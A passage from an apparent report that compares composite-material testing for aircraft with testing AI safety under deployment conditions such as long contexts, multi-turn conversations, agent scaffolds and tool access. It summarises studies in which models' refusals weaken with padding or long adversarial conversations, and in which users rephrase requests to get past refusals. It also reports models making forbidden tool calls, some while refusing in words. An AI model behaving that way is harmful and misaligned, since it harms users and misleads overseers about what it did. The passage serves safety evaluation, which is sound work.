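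Category 5 is severe damage from abnormal events that the design criteria do not cover. The FAA's examples include a service vehicle hitting the aircraft hard, an abnormally hard landing, and a part that comes off in flight and strikes the structure behind it. Nobody has to show that the aircraft can survive these events, but the people who operate it must know that such events can cause hidden damage and must report them at once. Engineers and maintenance staff then choose an inspection to suit the event.

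This works only if somebody notices the event. The FAA makes structural engineers responsible for providing enough damage resistance that a Category 5 event will be obvious to the people present. It concedes that some of these events leave no clear visible mark, particularly on composites. Safety then depends on a report from the driver who hit the aircraft or the pilot who landed it. An aircraft can therefore be safe without a complete list of conditions, provided that the events left off the list are rare and somebody reports them.

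### A list for AI

A first list of deployment conditions for a language model might look like the one below. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

| Condition | Possible scale | Natural maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Length of context | Tokens | The context window, the most text the model can take in at once |
| Length of conversation | Turns | None, if software summarises or drops earlier turns |
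| Tools | Number of tools | None |
| Permissions | Read only; reversible changes; irreversible or outside actions | The top of the scale |
| Scaffold | Model calls per request | None |
| User's language | Amount of training text in that language | No fixed end, because users can mix languages or invent codes |
| User's expertise | Qualifications, or score on a test of the subject | None that testers agree on |
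| Autonomous run | Steps or hours between human checks | None |
| Subject and purpose of the request | No obvious scale | None |

Some of these scales are better than others. Two testers counting tokens or turns would get the same answer. The number of model calls describes a scaffold poorly, since two scaffolds that each make ten calls may pass on different parts of the original request. Expertise is even harder to measure, because a pharmacist may know a lot about drug interactions but very little about how language models go wrong. Testers also have to measure the effect of each condition separately, and some conditions may not matter.

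The context window is the closest match in the table to a panel's maximum moisture content, because a tester can fill it completely and no user can exceed it. But it limits only the amount of text, and a million tokens of weather reports may affect a model very differently from a million tokens of somebody arguing for a dangerous request. Moisture content has a milder version of this problem, since two laminates with the same average moisture can have it distributed differently through their thickness. The Joint Advanced Materials and Structures Center of Excellence planned tests to see how much that matters. Still, the possible distributions of water in a flat panel are simple enough to calculate, unlike the possible contents of a context window.

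Records of use can help set test limits where there is no natural maximum. Engineers based their temperature limits on records of how hot and cold places get, rather than on a law of physics, and decided how many of the extremes to leave out. An operator with usage logs could similarly set a limit at the conversation length that only 1% of conversations exceed in the most demanding month. The operator could then compare the test limits with later use, as engineers did with the dismantled stabiliser.

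Logs are a weaker guide to a model's future use than weather records are to future weather, because people change how they use a model as it improves. They will give longer documents and harder tasks to a model that handles them well, and a new tool can create a kind of use for which no logs exist. The weather does not change in response to a better composite, so an operator would have to renew the limits for a model much more often.

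### Limiting use instead of predicting it

Developers of automated vehicles specify where and when their system may drive, rather than trying to list everything a car could meet on the world's roads. They call these limits the operational design domain. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE International that defines levels 0 to 5 of driving automation. A domain can restrict geography, weather, time of day and the type of road or traffic. For example, a robotaxi service might cover the mapped streets of one city at up to 45 miles an hour, but not in snow.

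The standard also describes what a system must do when it is about to leave its domain. A Level 3 system prompts a human driver to take over, while a Level 4 system must reach a safe state by itself, for instance by pulling over and stopping. Only a Level 5 system is not limited to a particular domain, and even it only has to handle roads and conditions that a reasonably skilled human driver could manage, which would exclude driving through a flood.

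Software can enforce many such limits for a language model. The operator of the hospital assistant in the earlier invented example could accept records of up to 100,000 tokens, end each conversation after 20 turns, and admit only signed-in clinical staff. It could also give the model read-only access to patient files and never let it run unattended. The software would refuse any request outside these limits or pass it to a person. This gives AI developers an advantage over aircraft makers, who cannot keep humid air away from a wing.

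Trail of Bits has proposed extending such domains to AI, and recent work on safety cases takes a similar approach. Lee and colleagues tie each safety case to a specific operating context, and their templates require claims specific to that context. They apply the method to a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, a much narrower task than general conversation. Language models still have no widely adopted equivalent of the vehicle standard, with agreed attributes and agreed behaviour at the boundary. Two operators who both claim to have defined a domain may therefore have limited different things.

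### Does a general-purpose model have a domain?

The argument that these conditions can't be listed in advance starts with how developers make language models. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries and known failure modes. But a language model learns from a simple objective, such as predicting the next token, and its developers find out afterwards what it can do. Its risks also change with fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the scaffold and the place of use. A developer who sells access to such a model may not know whether the buyer is building a homework helper or a trading system. That developer would be claiming the equivalent of Level 5, but without the comparison to a human driver, which puts some limits on Level 5.

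The reply is that people use products rather than bare models, and each product has a purpose, a group of users and a set of tools that somebody chose. The model's developer does not need to list every condition if each company that builds on the model lists the conditions for its own product.

Composites give this reply some support, because they are general-purpose too. A prepreg supplier does not know whether a customer will make a wing or a cabin door. The Department of Defense's handbook of composite data, *MIL-HDBK-17-1F*, therefore publishes strengths at environmental extremes that bracket most applications, so that the needs of one application don't dictate how everyone characterises a material. Users must decide whether the data suit their own structure and environment, and most have to run further tests. Similarly, an AI developer would test its model with a full context window,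 the highest permissions and very long runs, and the hospital would test its assistant within its own limits.

Bracketing requires an order from mild to severe, and some reason to think that nothing worse happens between the points tested. Temperature usually meets both requirements. Context length has an order, but a model might still do worse at half the context window than at the full window. The subjects of requests have no such order, so a developer cannot test one extreme request and infer from a safe response that the model will respond safely to all the others.

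The handbook suggests another way to shorten the list. Before a full-scale test, engineers identify the most critical way each design feature could fail, then choose the environment that produces that failure. The hospital could likewise start with the harms it most fears. To test for wrong doses, it could give the model a long record containing several drug charts. To test for leaks of patient data, it could give the model a tool that can send messages outside the hospital. This keeps the list manageable but covers only harms that somebody has thought of. Lee and colleagues cite prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions meant to redirect it, as a problem that emerged only when people tested systems in deployment-like conditions.

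A product's purpose also does not stop users from asking about other things. A nurse may ask the hospital assistant about a tax form or a relative's immigration case, and token limits will not prevent this. To block such requests, the operator would need a filter, which will sometimes be wrong. If staff send 1,000 off-topic requests a day and the filter misses 2% of them, 20 a day will reach the model under conditions for which nobody has measured a knockdown factor.

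The reply therefore works best for products with a narrow task and software that keeps them to it, like the tender evaluator. It fails for a public chat assistant, whose purpose is to answer whatever people ask. The operator can still limit tokens, turns, tools and running time, and measure factors for those, but can only sample the subjects people have asked about so far.

### Users who look for the worst condition

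When an AI model refuses a request, some users rephrase it, set it in a story or translate it, and keep whatever works. A wing in service may meet severe weather, but nobody is varying the heat and humidity to find a combination that breaks it.

Such users make frequency a poor guide to which conditions matter. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 ways of phrasing a harmful request gets an unsafe answer. Someone who asks once has a 0.01% chance of hitting on one. If a person or a program tries n phrasings independently, the chance of at least one success is

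1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is about 10% for 1,000 attempts and 63% for 10,000. Real attackers can do better than this, because they learn from each refusal. Once one of them publishes a phrasing that works, others can succeed on the first attempt. A 1-percent rule like the one for weather would leave this condition out because so few users create it, though they may account for most of the serious harm.

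Aircraft engineers search for the worst case with a test called an impact survey. They strike a representative structure in many places with blunt and sharp objects of different sizes, looking for the impacts that do the most serious damage while being hardest to detect. The FAA tells them to consider a wide range of causes, including dropped tools, hail and runway debris, until they have enough service experience to narrow the range. It also warns that the most severe impacts that could occur may not appear in service records. AI developers do something comparable, called red-teaming, when they employ people to attack a model before release.

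Finding nothing is stronger evidence in an impact survey than in red teaming. A tool dropped from a given height carries a known energy, so engineers can test at that maximum. If they find no dangerous spot, they have some reason to think that few exist. A red team has no equivalent maximum to test at, so even if it finds nothing in a week, a more skilled attacker with a month and an automated search may still succeed.

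Testers could treat attack as a separate condition and measure it by effort, counted in attempts, hours or computation, while noting the attackers' skill. They would then report how the failure rate rises with effort instead of giving one factor for "hostile users". The operator can partly limit attackers' effort by capping requests per account or suspending accounts after repeated attempts. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts or practising on a similar model elsewhere, so this limit is much harder to enforce than one on tokens.

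Reporting, which is how Category 5 damage to aircraft is meant to be caught, is also weaker for AI systems. A nurse who gets strange advice from the hospital assistant may well report it, as a driver should after hitting an aircraft. But a person who has worked hard to get a harmful answer has a strong reason not to report it, because they want the method to keep working. The operator has to find such cases in the logs without a report, and a successful attack may look like an ordinary conversation.

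## How much do long contexts and long conversations change a model's behaviour?

Context length is the condition most like ageing that an AI tester might consider. It builds up in use, because every message, document and tool result adds to the text the model takes in. A tester can also impose it by adding a chosen number of tokens or turns. Unlike ageing, a long context leaves the model itself unchanged, so its effect should disappear when the user starts a new conversation, unless software carries notes over from the old one.

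### Padding a harmful task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how context length affects agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents simulated tools and asks them to do harmful tasks, such as committing fraud, as well as benign ones. They chose the easiest version of its 44 harmful tasks, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that any failure would come more from length than from difficulty. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks.

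These are the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% at 200,000 | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell slightly up to 50,000, then jumped near the limit | Fell by 10 percentage points |
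| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Very high at every length, up to 150,000 | Stable up to 10,000, not tested beyond |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper's abstract and results section are inconsistent. The abstract gives a fall in the refusal rate from about 80% to about 10%, but the results section describes the rate at 200,000 tokens as half the original, which would be about 40%. If each harmful request that the model does not refuse counts as a failure, the failure rate rose from about 20% to either 60% or 90%, a ratio of 3 or 4.5. For GPT-4.1-nano, the failure rate fell from 95% to 60%, a ratio of 0.63. The same amount of padding moved the two models in opposite directions, so no single factor for "200,000 tokens of padding" can apply to both.

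### Loss of ability and loss of refusal

Refusals are only half of the measurement, because an agent completes a harmful task only if it is both willing and able. Roughly,

harm score = ability × (1 − refusal rate)

where the harm score is the proportion of the harmful work that the agent completes. For GPT-4.1-nano, the benign tasks suggest that ability halved at 200,000 tokens. Multiplying that 0.50 by the 0.63 for refusals gives 0.32, close to the threefold drop in harm score that Hadeliya and colleagues report. The match may be partly luck, since the figures are approximate and any refusals of benign tasks would count in both factors. Still, it suggests that most of the apparent gain in safety came from the model getting worse at its job.

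Separating ability from refusal matters more for Grok 4 Fast. It refused far fewer harmful tasks at 200,000 tokens, but it could no longer complete even benign ones. A tester who looked only at the harm score would conclude that the padding had made the model safe. If a later version could complete tasks at that length but still refused as rarely, it might complete three to four and a half times as many harmful tasks as the current model does without padding. Testers therefore need to run benign tasks of similar difficulty at every length and report separate factors for ability and refusal.

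Even the refusal factor is hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals in long contexts, and a model that has lost track of its task among random tokens might well decline it. A small share of refusals also came only after the agent had called at least one tool. Longer contexts raised this share, especially for Grok 4 Fast. These late refusals count as safe, although the agent may already have gathered information for the harmful task.

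The type of padding also changed the effect. GPT-4.1-nano's harm scores stayed highest with fiction, followed by related articles and random tokens, and were lowest with descriptions of other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, padding after the task did more damage than padding before it. The number of tokens is therefore an incomplete measure of the dose. The paper also acknowledges that the experiment did not use the tool outputs and code that fill an agent's context in practice.

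The shape of the effect also differed between models. GPT-4.1-nano declined gradually. Grok 4 Fast collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, a threshold somewhat like the glass transition of a resin. That range is only 2.5% to 5% of its advertised window, and an operator could not have found the threshold from the specification. The hospital in the earlier example, which accepts records of up to 100,000 tokens, would have set its limit too high for this model. DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly more harm with moderate padding than with none or with a nearly full window, so a test at the maximum length would have missed its worst case.

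### When the extra text is part of the work

An agent can ignore padding, but in real use it often has to read the extra text. Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested this in *LOCA-bench* with 15 tasks that they could enlarge without changing the instructions. In one task, the agent collects exam details from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet, and the researchers lengthened it by adding courses, announcements and emails. They measured length as the number of tokens the agent would need to read, and ran each model 75 times at each of seven lengths.

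The table gives the accuracy at 8,000 tokens and the knockdown factor at longer lengths, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy at 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 72.0% | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
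| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 78.7% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The effect is a fairly smooth curve for the first three models, but DeepSeek-V3.2 drops sharply between 64,000 and 96,000 tokens, probably because its context window is shorter, at about 130,000 tokens. The agent's own reasoning and tool calls also took up space in it, and the software discarded the oldest text once the window was full.

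The models' ranking changes with context length. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 24 percentage points at 8,000 tokens but trails it at 128,000 and 256,000, so a buyer who compared them on short tasks would choose the weaker model for long ones. The published averages don't fully show this. The 68.1% reported for Claude Opus 4.5 matches its average over the first six lengths, but its average over all seven is 60.5%.

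These factors probably overstate the effect of length itself, because a longer version of the task also contains more work, and a run counts as a success only if the final result is entirely correct. Suppose an agent handles each entry correctly 99% of the time, whatever the length. It would complete a 10-entry task correctly in 90% of runs and a 100-entry task in 37%, which gives a factor of 0.40 even though its reliability per entry is unchanged. Similarly, an engineer couldn't isolate the effect of moisture if the wet coupons were also longer than the dry ones.

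In the transcripts, Zeng and colleagues also found changes in behaviour, including failures in long contexts that were rare in short ones. One agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that met the criteria, and stopped. Another read a vibration value of 1.61 correctly and later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also ignored explicit instructions more often, such as an instruction to keep the column names in a file. LOCA-bench measures ability, but ignoring instructions matters for safety too because operators often put their safety rules in the same context.

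The software around the model changed the result at a fixed context length. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 34.0% of runs with the basic agent loop used for all the models, and in 26.7% with Claude Agent, a framework from its developer, Anthropic. Claude Agent encouraged the model to hand work to subagents, which sometimes lacked the tools they needed and filled the context with irrelevant text. The gap between the two is only five or six runs out of 75, so chance could explain it. The model succeeded in 49.3% of runs when it called tools by writing code, an Anthropic method that keeps intermediate results out of the context. The factor at 128,000 tokens, relative to the original 8,000-token result, therefore ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 depending on the software.

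### Spreading a request over several turns

Even a short conversation can affect a model. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems and split each into pieces. In a problem about making snowballs, the simulated user first asks how long the job will take, then gives the production rate, the number wanted and the melting rate in separate messages. The researchers compared this with giving the whole instruction at once, using 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

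Performance fell by 39% on average, a knockdown factor of 0.61. In a control that put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

This result looks the most like a material property of all those on long contexts and conversations. The factor lay between 0.51 and 0.66 for every model, from small open ones to the best commercial models of early 2025. It varied more between tasks than between models. For GPT-4.1, the factor calculated from the published scores is 0.77 for arithmetic but 0.49 for database queries.

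In a smaller experiment with two models and 31 instructions, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the loss, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. A cap on the number of turns would help with this problem only if it allowed a single turn.

The conversations also made results more erratic. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and measured the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores. That gap more than doubled on average in multi-turn use, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%. Because the scatter changes this much, an analyst could not pool the two conditions as is done for composites, and multiplying a single-turn allowable by 0.61 would give too high a value. Lowering the temperature to zero, to make the output less random, cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points for single prompts, but only from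 41.0 to 31.8 in conversation.

Researchers disagree about how far the factor applies to real users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), which puts the loss at about 30%, notes that the simulated users never corrected the model's wrong assumptions. It recovered much of the lost performance by rewriting the users' messages to make their intent clear. Laban and colleagues think their simulation is more likely to understate the loss, because their simulated users always supplied all the necessary information and never strayed from the subject.

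One of their tests suggests that unclear messages are only part of the cause. When the user restated the whole instruction at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's average score over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when the user gave the whole instruction in one message at the start. The model recovered only about half of the loss, even though the last message contained everything it needed. The earlier turns, including the model's own wrong answers, seem to have kept its score down.

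### Safety over successive turns

*TAF-MED* (2026) measured the safety of medical guidance in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first responses, 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses. The failure rate rose to 2.4 times its first-turn level at the second turn, then fell to 2.0 times that level at the third.

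At least one response was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. That figure makes the change in behaviour look larger than it was, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. Three independent responses with a constant failure rate of 26.4% would produce at least one failure in about 60% of conversations. The rates at each turn are the better basis for a knockdown factor.

The content of the user's messages mattered at least as much as the number of turns. Of the conversations that began safely, 21.5% became unsafe at the second turn when the user asked about obtaining a drug, and 79.9% did when the user compared themselves with other people. Models also differed. One had a lower unsafe rate than GPT-5.4 Mini at the first turn (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its initially safe conversations later became unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Multiplying both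 models' first-turn rates by the same average factor would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

A longer experiment provides the best evidence for an effect that accumulates. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed simulated conversations to a depth of 101. The share of safe responses started close to 100%, fell to roughly 45% by depth 11, and continued to decline. The lowest rate in the study was 15%, for Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a small open model. Meanwhile, the simulated user's messages generally became safer. If only the latest message mattered, the responses should have become safer too, so the conversation history must have affected them.

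The failure rate at each depth is a more useful measure of this decline than a ratio of failures, because the ratio depends heavily on the starting rate. If 1% of responses were unsafe at the start, the ratio at depth 11 would be 55, and if 0.1% were unsafe, it would be 550. The hospital's limit of 20 turns would come too late to prevent most of the early decline if its users behaved like the simulated ones. The simulated users were adversarial, though, and ordinary staff would probably cause a smaller decline.

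### What developers report

OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions and that parts of the safety training "may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a person to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. The post does not give a rate for these failures or the conversation length at which they begin.

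Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It does not specify whether the 95% refers to responses or whole conversations. If it refers to responses, and failures are independent, a 50-response conversation would have up to a 92% chance of containing at least one failure, compared with at most 5% if it refers to conversations.

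OpenAI's tests resemble conditioning in one respect. The system card for GPT-5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, describes very long conversations whose earlier turns already contain undesired behaviour from past models. The tester gives the model a bad history instead of waiting for one to develop, much as a laboratory soaks a coupon before breaking it. But calculating a knockdown factor also requires the result for the same model without that history. OpenAI mostly compares a new model with an older one under the same difficult conditions, which shows whether the new model is better but not how much the conditions worsen its behaviour.

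More recent figures have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many failures remain. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

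The same work shows why matching requests is harder in conversation. An ordinary question may become dangerous once earlier messages have revealed the user's intention, and the model should then respond more cautiously. A long history can help a model recognise danger as well as weaken its safeguards. Testers who ask the same question with and without the history have to judge the two answers by different standards, so the ratio reflects the change of standard as well as the change in behaviour.

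Developers can also reduce the effect by training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long autonomous runs, and that training a model to remember its instructions helped it stay within them for longer. A knockdown factor measured before such training would overstate the loss afterwards. The paper also recommends evaluations that match the length of real use.

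OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users respond to the model's answers over extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. The score is the percentage of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies, so a conversation with one serious failure in 50 model messages would score 98% wherever the failure occurred. For readers to calculate a knockdown factor for conversation length, OpenAI would have to report separate scores for early and late messages.

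## How much do tools and agent software change a model's behaviour?

An operator chooses the software around a model, so a tester can run the same requests with and without it. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a preprint that David Gringras revised in October 2026, does this on a large enough scale to be the closest equivalent in AI testing to a conditioning study. Gringras registered his main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. He then ran four safety benchmarks on six models, using direct prompts and three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 scored responses.

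The benchmarks measure social bias (BBQ), answers based on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks), and whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench combined). The table gives the pooled results, with ratios calculated from the published rates.

| Set-up | How it works | Safe responses | Ratio of failures |
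|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | One call to the model | 75.9% | 1 |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and calling tools | 75.1% | 1.03 |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% | 1.04 |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task, separate calls ("workers") answer the parts, and a final call combines them | 68.6% | 1.30 |

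Gringras decided in advance to treat anything within 2 percentage points of the baseline as equivalent, and ReAct and multi-agent both met that test. Map-reduce lost 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1. The 2-point margin is reasonable when about a quarter of responses fail at baseline, but for a model that fails once in 1,000 responses, a 2-point rise in the failure rate would mean 21 times as many failures.

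The pooled figures also hide large effects on single benchmarks. Map-reduce cut the TruthfulQA score from 83.5% to 64.2%, which more than doubled the failure rate, but it raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. Part of that gain came from models refusing fewer harmless requests. Llama 4 also refused fewer dangerous requests, and its failure rate on those tripled from 5.6% to 16.8%. The multi-agent critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on the BBQ questions whose passage gives the answer.

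### How splitting a task loses the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually omits the answer options from what it passes to the workers. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found the options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. Most workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call, which received the options again, had to match their answers to those options.

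A materials laboratory would have a similar problem if soaking a coupon loosened the bonded tabs that the test machine grips. The recorded load would fall even if the laminate were as strong as before.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions. Opus 4.6 failed 11 of these with a direct prompt, 43 under map-reduce, and 14 under map-reduce when the workers could see the options. Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss under map-reduce for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The workers' new prompt also told them to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed.

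Longer reasoning does not seem to explain why map-reduce lowers scores. When Gringras asked five models to reason at length without splitting the task, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter more than the number of calls it makes. In a separate experiment, a chain of four calls with minimal instructions moved BBQ scores by less than 4 points. When the instructions were to look aggressively for bias, the same four calls lowered every model's score, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mistral Large 2. Most of this loss came from questions whose passage gave the answer, because models answered "unknown" to them more often. A knockdown factor for "a four-step scaffold" would therefore be too vague to use without the instructions.

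The map-reduce loss still matters to anyone who uses such software. If the hospital assistant split a nurse's question and left the patient's allergy out of one part, it could give dangerous advice even though the model itself was no more prone to doing so. The operator would need to fix the software, and a safer model might not help.

### Question format and scoring

Gringras found effects of similar or larger size from changing the question format, which has nothing to do with deployment. He gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table leaves out ten factual questions on which the difference was small and not statistically significant.

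| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Gringras treats the gaps of about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions as measurement effects, because the scoring changes along with the question. A program reads the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, while another language model judges the open-ended answers. The gap therefore reflects the whole procedure and cannot show that a model became safer. Scoring alone can change a conclusion. Detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings.

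The format effect looks even larger as a ratio of failures. The published BBQ rates correspond to 34 failures in 600 multiple-choice answers and 5 in 600 open-ended ones, a ratio of nearly 7, compared with about 1.9 for map-reduce on the same benchmark. A tester who measured the baseline in one format and the deployment condition in the other could report a large knockdown, or a large gain, caused entirely by the difference in format.

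However, question format does not fully explain why scores fell with map-reduce. Models scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA when the questions were open-ended, but they scored lower with map-reduce, which gives its workers open-ended questions. The loss may occur when the final call turns the workers' answers back into a multiple-choice answer, but the experiments do not isolate that step.

### Opposite effects on the same questions

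The sycophancy results show that a scaffold's effect can depend heavily on the model. Each figure below is the share of answers in which the model did not simply side with the user.

| Model | Direct prompt | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
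| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Map-reduce changed the sycophancy results of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions, narrowing the gap between them from 38 points to less than 3, although the average change was only +0.4 points. The condition seems to pull different models towards a similar rate more than it multiplies each model's failure rate. A ratio describes this change badly, because it would be 1.33 for Opus 4.6 and 0.79 for Llama 4.

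Gringras offers a possible reason for the reversal. When a model splits the task, it sometimes copies the user's political leaning, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus 4.6 did so on 50% of the questions and Llama 4 on 26%. Both models sided with the user more often when they had copied such details. However, he looked for this pattern after seeing the results. The questions on which a model copies the user's views may also differ from the rest in other ways.

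### Limits of the study

Gringras built most of his testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, so small decisions about prompt layout or answer extraction may have suited that model. Without Opus 4.6, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of ReAct and multi-agent are no longer statistically significant. Opus 4.6 lost more under map-reduce than any other model, so a simple bias in its favour is unlikely to explain the main finding. But leaving it out does not remove its influence on the software, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a pipeline built using a different model.

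The questions he first registered as the study's sycophancy test turned out to measure factual knowledge, so he added the current sycophancy benchmark later. He fixed the design of the format experiment before running it but did not register the design. The benchmarks measure fairly mild failures, and he did not test for deception or for help with weapons.

The scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. In the clinical study mentioned earlier, by contrast, deployment condition mattered most. A condition that explains little of the variation can still be important. At room temperature, the 25/50/25 open-hole laminate described earlier is nearly twice as strong in tension as in compression. Heat and moisture make a much smaller difference to its compressive strength, but engineers still run the hot-wet tests.

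Scaffolds can have larger effects on ability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. According to *Mingbird* (2026), a later paper on agent software, a single model's scores in that comparison differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds. The two papers cite conflicting evidence on whether models keep the same ranking when the scaffold changes.

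### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

The ReAct result provides little evidence about the effect of tool access because the only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt, none of which could move money or open a patient's file. Models called them in about a quarter of the runs.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested tools of that more serious kind, though they scored the calls without executing them. They wrote matched versions of harmful requests, some for plain chat and others for a model with tools that could, for example, place trades, change grades or retrieve patient records. Fixed rules flagged 20 kinds of forbidden call. All five models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. When given tools, each model made an unsafe call on between 10% and 52% of the requests that it refused in chat.

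That measure counts changes in only one direction. It leaves out requests that a model accepted in chat but did not act on with tools, so it needs to be read alongside the overall rates.

| Model | Harmful requests not refused in chat | Unsafe calls with tools | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
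| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

If every request not refused in chat counts as a failure, the ratio of failures with tools to failures in chat is 2.2 for Qwen3-14B and 1.2 for Llama 3.1 70B, but below 1 for the other three models. Tools therefore appear to make most of these models safer, but this is partly because some of them seldom call tools at all. Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on only 40% of benign requests. As with padded contexts, a model can appear safer because it is less able to do the task.

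A model's refusal in chat was still a poor predictor of whether it would act on the request when given tools. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, and the published rates imply about 62% for those it had not refused. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the versions with tools were also worded differently, often naming a specific tool. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the tools.

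To look for a cause inside the models, they compared internal activity on harmful and benign chat prompts and identified a signal associated with refusal. Tools weakened this signal in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring it to its chat level removed 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma 3 27B, which made few to begin with, but only 13% to 34% in the others. In most of the cases where an unsafe call was removed, the model called no tool at all, so restoring the signal would also interfere with useful work. The signal explains only part of the effect of tools, whereas engineers can attribute most of a hot, wet coupon's loss of strength to softened resin.

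Larger commercial models show the same split between words and actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that each sometimes refused a request in its final message after already making the forbidden tool call. Even when the operator's standing instructions stressed safety, this happened 219 times, in roughly 5% of the runs containing a request for a forbidden action. The wording of those instructions changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. Most of the requests were deliberate attempts to get round the model's safeguards, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

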